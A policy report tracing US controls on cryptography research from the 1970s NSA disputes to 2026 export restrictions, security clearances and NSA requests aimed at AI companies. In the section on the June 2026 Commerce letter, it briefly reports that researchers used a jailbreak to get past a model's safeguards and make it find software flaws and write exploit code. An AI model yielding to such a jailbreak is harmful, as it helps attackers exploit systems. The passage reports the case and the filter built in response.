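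Schwartz advised the two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not to present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long case would do more harm to a new PhD than to a tenured professor. The students wanted to go ahead anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On October 10 they stood on stage while Hellman presented their work.

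Lawyers at MIT advised Rivest to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper, according to the mathematician Susan Landau's essay *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. About 7,000 people had asked for a copy. He and his colleagues later decided to resume the mailings and present the work at the conference. The government prosecuted nobody, but one employee's letter had interrupted the distribution of a major paper and kept two students from speaking, without any official finding of wrongdoing.

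### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government much firmer powers, but only over people who applied for patents. An inventor normally publishes the details of an invention in exchange for the exclusive right to use it for a limited time. A secrecy order stops this exchange. The House committee described the procedure as it stood in 1980:

1. Patent examiners with security clearances compare each application with lists of sensitive subjects from the defense agencies.
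2. They show possible matches to the agencies concerned.
3. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue an order. It can question the request but cannot refuse it.
4. The inventor may not disclose the invention and cannot receive a patent while the order lasts. The maximum penalty for willful disclosure was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.
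5. The order expires after a year unless the agency renews it.

Until March 1979 the yearly limit had no practical effect, because orders stayed in force throughout the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950. Inventors could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but only three appeals had reached the department since 1958, and in each case the agency withdrew the order before the secretary decided. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could also seek compensation, but the committee called this right "more illusory than real".

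Most secrecy orders covered inventions that were already secret. In the 1979 fiscal year the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings, usually from the government or its contractors. The other 43 covered unmarked applications, so the order might be the inventor's first sign that the government objected. The system still exists. The Federation of American Scientists reported 5,520 orders in force at the end of September 2014.

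### The Davida and Nicolai orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented a device that used encryption to protect computers. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order did not explain what the danger was, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal.

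The order was almost impossible to obey in a university. Davida first heard of it by telephone, while several students were waiting in his office. The department secretary might already have sent his technical report to people who had asked for it, and he had described some of the work in a grant proposal. The government wanted the names of people who had received the report, so he would have to involve his colleagues. He worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

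The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the head of the NSF for help, and newspapers soon picked up the story. Inman set up a senior committee to check requests that middle managers had previously approved alone. The committee decided that the order against Davida was unwarranted, and the Patent Office lifted it in June. Inman explained that the material was already public. He also said that the NSA could not have sought an order if Davida had published in an academic journal.

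At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order on a voice scrambler for telephones and radios invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Time magazine reported that the device cost about $100, far less than similar products. According to the magazine, the agency had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and they had refused both.

This request went through the new, stricter review, but two NSA directorates still disagreed with it. A declassified NSA history, quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that one official considered it "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. Inman asked for the order anyway, saying he preferred to err on the side of national security in doubtful cases.

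Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the story attracted wide publicity. The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, 1978. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) points out that the one-year period in which Nicolai's group could apply abroad and keep its original filing date ended soon after, on October 20. The group received its American patent in early 1980.

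Both orders ended because the NSA changed its mind under public pressure. Inventors with less support from a university or the press would have had to rely on an appeals process that had produced no decisions in two decades.

### Inman's case for limits

In October 1978, Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He set out his argument more fully in a speech the following January. He warned that academics might independently discover methods the NSA used to break foreign codes, and that other countries would then improve their encryption. He also warned that academics might publish ideas that helped foreign governments defeat American encryption devices.

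The long life of encryption equipment made the second danger more serious. Mitchel Wallerstein, a staff consultant to a National Academies panel, explained in an appendix to its report, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), that the government was still using some encryption machines from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes and equipment to last until 2030. A new paper could therefore weaken a device that the government expected to use for decades.

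Inman said that existing law gave him few ways to prevent this. The export rules covered equipment and closely related technical information, secrecy orders covered patent applications, and as far as he knew nothing restricted publication within the United States. He was interested in powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, which is also the model for the classified AI research that Mark and Scher considered. But he did not want to end private research, and he proposed several limits on any new restrictions:

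- They should cover only a small core of critical information, which the law should define as clearly as secrecy allowed.
- The government should have to prove the need for each restriction and get a court's approval.
- Anyone who lost money should receive full and prompt compensation.

These protections were much stronger than those in the Invention Secrecy Act. But outsiders could not check the danger Inman described, which weakened his case. He told Congress in 1980 that academics had so far found nothing new to the government, and that the NSA was more worried about what they might discover in the next ten years. He said he could not share the evidence in public.

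His denials about the Data Encryption Standard also make his assurances harder to accept. In the 1979 speech he called it "totally false" that the NSA had intervened to weaken the standard. Corrigan-Gibbs cites declassified documents showing that the agency had pushed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56.

The declassified history also records that a bill to restrict cryptographic research was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer military limits on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of restricting academic freedom. Inman turned to voluntary cooperation.

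### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The others were mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators. The group first met in March 1980.

The academic members had no security clearances, so they could not see the NSA's evidence. At Schwartz's suggestion, they provisionally accepted that public research might sometimes endanger national security. In May they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, meaning government restrictions imposed before publication, without yet deciding whether it was desirable. The House committee complained that by mid-September the members still had no copy of a 1978 opinion in which the Justice Department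 doubted that the existing export restrictions on research were constitutional.

The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It was still drafting a voluntary system in October 1980 and approved a two-year trial on January 5, 1981, although some histories date the system to 1980. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for advice. The NSA's director would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice.

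Davida was the only member to dissent. He objected that officials could not reliably separate basic research from practical applications. As he had already told Congress, microprocessors let engineers turn an abstract procedure into a working encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that withholding results would damage the field. He thought the NSA should protect its position in "the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

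Outside the group, opinion was divided. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* warned that researchers who refused might face harsher legislation. In July 1981, an NSF advisory panel called the review "unnecessary" and "unprecedented", arguing that cryptography was no more dangerous than many other areas of basic research. The panel thought people treated cryptography differently because one agency had controlled it for nearly 30 years.

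### Did the review make a difference?

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure by 1982. The NSA raised security concerns about two, and the authors and the agency settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, writing about two years after the group's recommendations, gave a total of 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Her lower total is hard to reconcile with Wallerstein's, since the cumulative count should not fall over time. In both accounts, objections were rare.

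Pierce considered the system a failure and quoted the journalist James Bamford's remark that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But Wallerstein estimated that the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so even 35 submissions would have been a substantial share. Some of them may not show support for the new system, though, because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged its authors to submit papers but did not check whether they had.

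The review arguably worked because the NSA asked for so little. Researchers could cooperate without giving up the right to publish, and the NSA got an early look at their work without a fight in Congress or the courts. The field also suited this approach. Wallerstein described a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a single agency with the expertise to judge their papers. He doubted that other sciences shared these conditions. AI research doesn't share them, if only because so many more people work on it.

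A less favorable view is that the review had almost no effect on secrecy. Hellman and his colleagues had published public-key cryptography in 1976, and *Scientific American* had described RSA to a general audience in 1977, more than three years before the trial. Researchers also sent new papers to journals at the same time as to the NSA, often after sharing them with other researchers. Hellman said academics would "give 100 talks" about an idea before submitting it for publication.

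The evidence favors this second view if the purpose was to keep discoveries secret. Neither account of the review describes a paper that the NSA persuaded an author to withdraw, and the agency worried that a major breakthrough could be published despite the review. Inman later said that public research had harmed intelligence less than he feared, but he attributed this to years of low demand for strong encryption outside governments, rather than to the review. The review was more successful at keeping the NSA and academics talking. By Inman's account, it lasted about a decade, then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

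### The policies of 1982 and 1985

The National Academies panel for which Wallerstein wrote examined scientific secrecy more broadly. According to a later National Research Council summary, the panel concluded that trying to gain security through secrecy would discourage science and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. The panel recommended limits on contract clauses that control scientific information, which resemble the condition in Adleman's grant.

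Government policy was moving in the other direction. In April 1982 President Reagan ordered federal grant recipients to protect any of their own information that they believed needed classification, so researchers were the first to judge whether their work should be classified.

Reagan adopted a clearer rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If the government wanted to control the results of federally funded fundamental research, it had to classify them. Researchers could publish unclassified results freely unless a statute restricted them.

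The directive protected university scientists from informal demands for secrecy, but it did not cover research that companies paid for themselves, as frontier AI developers often do. It also made an exception for statutes, so the Invention Secrecy Act and the arms export law remained in force.

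## How do export rules and security clearances reach individual AI researchers?

Most proposals for licensing AI apply to companies, but two older controls apply to individuals. Export rules can require an employer to get a license before it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, even in an office in California. Security clearances apply to American citizens too, and limit classified work to people the government has investigated. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the export rules to cut off an AI company's foreign employees from the company's newest models. By December, according to unnamed sources, the NSA was considering clearances for people in the AI industry who study encryption.

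### Deemed exports

Under the EAR, the Commerce Department's export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Letting someone read a technical document or explaining a process aloud can count as a release. Letting someone use a finished program normally does not, because the user does not learn how it works.

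The regulations' definition of a "foreign person" excludes U.S. citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people granted asylum. An engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person until they get a green card. The Commerce Department determines a foreign person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats a Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

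When a job involves technology on Commerce's control list, the employer goes through several steps:

1. It checks whether releasing that technology to the employee's country requires a license.
2. It looks for an exception. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.
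3. If no exception applies, it files an application for that one employee, including a resume.
4. Officials assess the risk of "diversion", meaning that the technology could end up with someone who should not have it.
5. The employer keeps the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. They can attach conditions to their approval.

Before many skilled foreign workers start work, their employer must certify on the visa petition whether it needs an export license to employ them.

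Published information is generally exempt from the EAR, and so is most research that scientists intend to publish. An AI company's unpublished work does not automatically get these exemptions. In most industries, a company can list its controlled documents and restrict access to them, but an AI model can generate controlled information that nobody at the company has written down. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive such information in its answer, which could be a deemed export even if the model itself is not controlled.

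The company may also not know in advance which rules would cover the answer. The State Department's policy under its arms regulations, the ITAR, is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. According to the Just Security article, companies may therefore have to keep some employees out of weapons-related tests while letting them use the models for other work.

### Technology control plans and graded vetting

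Defense contractors, chip manufacturers and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They usually use a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

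An AI company would need to change the information security part of a plan designed for a few foreign employees. At other companies, a log of who opened which file shows who received controlled information. Because a model generates information on request, Just Security recommends logging what employees ask and what the model answers. These logs would help a company find and report violations, but they would also record much of a researcher's working day. The plan could then become a way to monitor everyone who uses the model.

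The article proposes checking employees according to the harm they could do with their access.

| Employee's access | Proposed checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most employees | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons and hacking abilities | Also travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries |
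| Ability to move model weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and factors such as foreign influence and debt |

Graded vetting has a precedent in the ITAR, where one exemption lets certain foreign companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries instead of excluding them by nationality alone. Such vetting is fairer than a ban on foreign employees because it depends more on what a person does, but it would still count family and professional ties abroad against people who had done nothing wrong. Limiting the checks to foreign employees would also miss American insiders, who can steal model weights just as easily.

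State law complicates the stricter checks. In California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a worker's background must describe the inquiry to the worker and get written permission. The worker can ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

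In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The government's help could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security favors an arrangement in which the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

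That would solve the company's problem, but an employee could lose a job because of a mistake in a file that neither the employee nor the company had seen. NSPM-11 sets no standards for the vetting and provides no appeal. It does not require any company to take part.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

The Commerce Department was much less selective a week later. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one new AI model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to selected organizations to help them defend their computer systems.

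On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the letter. It required Anthropic to apply for a license before any export of either of two AI models, "including deemed export", to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

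The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, as the company confirmed that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Ordinarily, the company would have applied for a license for each foreign employee who needed controlled technology. The letter made all foreign employees ineligible at once, whatever their nationality, job or record. If Lutnick used "foreign person" in its regulatory sense, employees with green cards could have kept their access.

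The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models worldwide, including for Americans. Its older models stayed available.

In his letter, Lutnick attributed the restrictions to the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, and he referred to users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he stated the danger without giving evidence for it, which fits Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details.

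Anthropic later described the evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. All the models it tested could write the same exploit.

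If this is right, blocking Fable 5 kept very little from a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic and the government negotiated for two weeks before Lutnick partly relented on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. It did the same for organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

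The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which the company had made safer for the public.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

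The restrictions were lifted only for these two models. Commerce could still restrict foreign researchers at other companies in the same way, and the June letters set no general test that would let a company predict whether it will.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop American companies from selling chip equipment to specific Chinese buyers. It had never used one this broadly.

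The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets Commerce require licenses where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. The firm describes several ways in which the letter went beyond earlier practice:

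- **The model as technology:** Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the other item.
- **Remote use as an export:** People normally use these models over the Internet and never receive a copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
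- **Every country at once:** The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreign people from anywhere.

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let Commerce control remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce did not yet have this power. The bill is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. Commerce's published opinions are stronger evidence against the letter, because companies had relied on them for years.

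Four House members, two from each party, questioned the decision in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the statute requires, and whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

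Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, testified at a July hearing that the letter did not go through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, so an application for one foreign employee can receive more scrutiny from other agencies than an order affecting all of a company's foreign employees.

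No court decided whether the letter was lawful, so Commerce could use the same argument again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter but dropped the case once access returned.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration had tried to control AI exports with a general rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025. The rule required licenses to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. Developers could read the threshold, estimate whether a planned model would exceed it, and comment on the rule before they had to comply.

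The 2026 letter covered access to two named models and gave no threshold. It reached far more people than the 2025 rule, which applied to transfers of model weights, but those transfers are harder to undo. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without any safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back, whereas an online user has to go through the developer's safeguards and can lose access at any time.

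The Trump administration rejected the 2025 rule as a burden on innovation. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Many accounts say it did so that month, but Mayer Brown was still describing it in June 2026 as a rule under a policy of non-enforcement. Thirteen months after the announcement, the department imposed a requirement stricter than the rule on one company by private letter.

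### Is the voluntary framework really a license?

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to rule out licensing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners, and work with officials to choose who gets it early. The order states that the section on this system does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

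In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the system "voluntary in form" but saw it as a substantial structure for reviewing models before release. After the June 12 letter, critics went further. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that companies now cooperate because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. It points to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on June 26 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a general launch.

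Kessler's testimony supports this charge. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies thinking of bypassing the voluntary process now know this. A company that expects an export restriction if it declines a review has little choice but to accept the review.

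Still, the system is in some ways worse for developers than licensing. An applicant for an export license knows what to file and eventually gets a decision. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot see the standards, the deadlines or any right of appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use this secrecy to favor a political party or a company in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out if it had.

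Despite the dispute, the center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases. Both want Congress to set the procedure, and the center wants it to include public disclosure and judicial review.

### How a security clearance works

Export rules mainly concern what a foreign person may learn. The government uses security clearances to decide whom to trust with its secrets. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own; a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information.

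The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Many of the questions go back seven or ten years, and lying on the form is a crime. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against official records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

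Officials then judge the results against 13 guidelines in a 2017 directive known as SEAD-4, which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, finances and personal conduct. They consider the whole person, so an old debt or a foreign relative does not automatically disqualify anyone, but they must resolve doubts in favor of national security. Even with a clearance, a person needs a job-related reason, called a "need to know", to see a particular classified file.

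The government can revoke a clearance at any time. It continually checks criminal, financial and other records, and an agency can suspend someone's access while it investigates a problem. A person facing denial or revocation generally receives written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and can reply and appeal. Contractors' employees can usually ask for a hearing. An appeal can take many months, and the person may be unable to do the job in the meantime.

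A clearance also brings duties, some of which never end:

- **Secrecy:** The holder signs an agreement not to disclose classified information, which remains binding after the job ends. Disclosing classified information about codes can bring up to ten years in prison.
- **Reporting:** The holder must tell the government about foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.
- **Prepublication review:** People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for review before they publish it, even after they leave.

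For AI companies, security clearances differ from export rules most in who can qualify. A permanent resident is not a "foreign person" under the EAR and needs no deemed-export license, but normally only American citizens can hold a clearance. In rare cases the government grants limited access to a noncitizen with special expertise. The Just Security article on vetting cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are now citizens, and others are Americans who studied abroad, so fewer than 70% would be ineligible. A clearance rule would still exclude many people whom the deemed-export rule does not restrict.

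Clearances also depend on the government having something to keep secret. The 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. It does not ordinarily cover a mathematical discovery that a company makes with its own money. To require clearances for such work, the government would need either the company's consent, for example through a contract, or some other legal authority. Constitutional limits might also apply.

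### The NSA's request to AI companies

The NSA is now interested in work of this kind. In 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to find new weaknesses in encryption. Axios reported on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress since the summer. The companies had not broken the main encryption systems, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the report.

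The government asked the companies to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption. The companies protect their own research, and the government does not control how well they do it. The NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary on the news site Digg that cites *The New York Times*.

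Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering rules to replace these informal requests. In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the story, two unnamed sources describe three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
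- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

The NSA had shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Unlike the voluntary review of papers in 1981, they would affect who may do the research.

### What is confirmed

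The public evidence is much firmer about the weaknesses in encryption than about what the NSA has asked for.

| Claim | Evidence as of December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some important encryption is weaker than experts had believed | Public announcement by the NSA and technology companies on December 2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses and are restricting their models' use for such work | The companies' joint statement of December 5 |
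| The government has a say in who sees sensitive findings | Interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in general terms |
| The NSA asked AI companies to pause | Unnamed sources, in reports from several news organizations |
| Anthropic paused in October and Google in November | Unnamed sources speaking to Reuters, only one of them for Anthropic |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources speaking to Reuters |
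| The administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models | Axios, without a named source |

The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred the news agency to the joint statement. In it, the two companies said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the Internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers was unaffected. They had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but did not announce a pause.

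Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, but Axios found it unclear whether all of them had. The request itself is well supported, because three news organizations reported it and Altman has publicly accepted the government's role. The clearance proposal rests on a single Reuters report. Constantin (2026) repeated it the next day in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* for The Next Web, which had not verified it independently.

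The Axios claim about rejected models would matter most for the debate over licensing if it is true, because it would mean that the government already decides through a secret process whether some models may go ahead. Axios named no models and gave no legal basis, so the claim is better treated as a lead than as fact.

### The dispute over the proposed rules

Altman supports a government role in code-breaking research. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called this research a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how companies do this work and "who sees what when". This position is narrower than his 2023 call for a licensing agency because it concerns one kind of research, and he did not endorse clearances.

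A delay could protect people because websites, banks and governments need time to replace weak encryption, and publishing an attack before they finish would help criminals and foreign spies. Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer encryption after the December announcement. A short pause with a clear end would suit this purpose.

Seeing findings first would also help the NSA with its other mission, intercepting foreign communications. An agency that learns of a weakness before anyone else can use it to read people's messages or warn them about it. Companies and the public would have to trust the agency to choose correctly, without seeing how it decided.

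Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure of weaknesses but opposes slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and other independent experts also argue that controls would harm national security.

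One of Reuters' sources said the pause had lasted nearly two months at Anthropic, while some estimates placed Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The comparison is rough, because the 90 days refer to AI models in general, and a Chinese company could be further behind, or ahead, in code-breaking. It still shows why a pause of a few weeks is easier to defend than an open-ended one.

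A clearance requirement would last longer than a pause and would divide research teams. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the most important work to Americans. The government might also classify work that a foreign cryptographer had already done, and one of Reuters' sources said the cryptographer would then no longer be allowed to see it.

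## Do the encryption rulings protect AI papers, code and model weights?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". In the 1990s, three people used it to challenge export rules that kept them from freely publishing encryption programs. Their cases made "code is speech" a popular slogan, and anyone who challenged an AI licensing law would probably cite them, but they are weaker precedents than the slogan suggests. Philip Karn lost, and Daniel Bernstein won an appeals court decision that the court withdrew less than five months later. Peter Junger persuaded another appeals court that the First Amendment protects source code, but that court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The rulings offer the most protection for AI papers, somewhat less for source code, and the least for model weights and online services.

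### The Justice Department's early warnings

Justice Department lawyers doubted the rules long before anyone sued. In May 1978 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sent President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, an opinion titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. It dealt with ideas that scientists and mathematicians developed without government supervision or support, and concluded that requiring a license to share them was unconstitutional because the rules lacked meaningful safeguards. The opinion left open the possibility of a narrower scheme with better safeguards. Admiral Inman told Congress in 1980 that the top lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with the opinion.

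The Office of Legal Counsel reviewed the arms rules again in 1981 and in a 1984 memo, *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*. By then it had drawn a distinction that is still useful for AI. It accepted that the government could require a license for the kind of help at issue in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals case about a company that helped a foreign enterprise develop sensitive technology. But a university lecturer, or an engineer discussing work with foreign friends at home, had no connection with what a listener might later do. The office concluded that, without something like a grave and immediate threat to national security, the government could not make them get a license just because someone might take the information abroad and use it to make weapons.

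In 1984 the State Department proposed an exemption for disclosures to full-time foreign employees. The Office of Legal Counsel pointed out that a professor would still need permission to share the same information with a student, a part-time employee or a visitor at a conference. It advised the department to narrow the rules itself instead of leaving that to the courts.

### Bans on publication and licenses to publish

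Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, partly because a prior restraint keeps the public from hearing the speech and judging it. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, another opinion from 1981, U.S. Department of Justice lawyers advised that the Commerce rules could cover "a far broader range of conduct" if they punished people afterward instead of requiring a license.

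Some prior restraints are bans on publishing particular information. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but lawyers now commonly treat this phrase as the test. Justice William Brennan would have required a danger comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea.

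The government has won a ban of this kind at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that free speech means little to people who have died in a nuclear war. A newspaper then published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. As Mark and Scher point out, no higher court reviewed the decision, so other courts do not have to follow it. The case also shows that an order against one publisher cannot keep information secret once another publisher has it.

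Other prior restraints are licensing schemes, in which people must get an official's permission before they speak. The government does not have to prove that each refusal would prevent a disaster, but it must limit the official's power. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. It also required the censor to go to court and prove that a film should be banned. Other Supreme Court decisions also require the law to contain clear standards. An official who can refuse for any reason, or never answer, can suppress speech without having to defend the decision. Applicants may also censor themselves to stay on good terms with the official.

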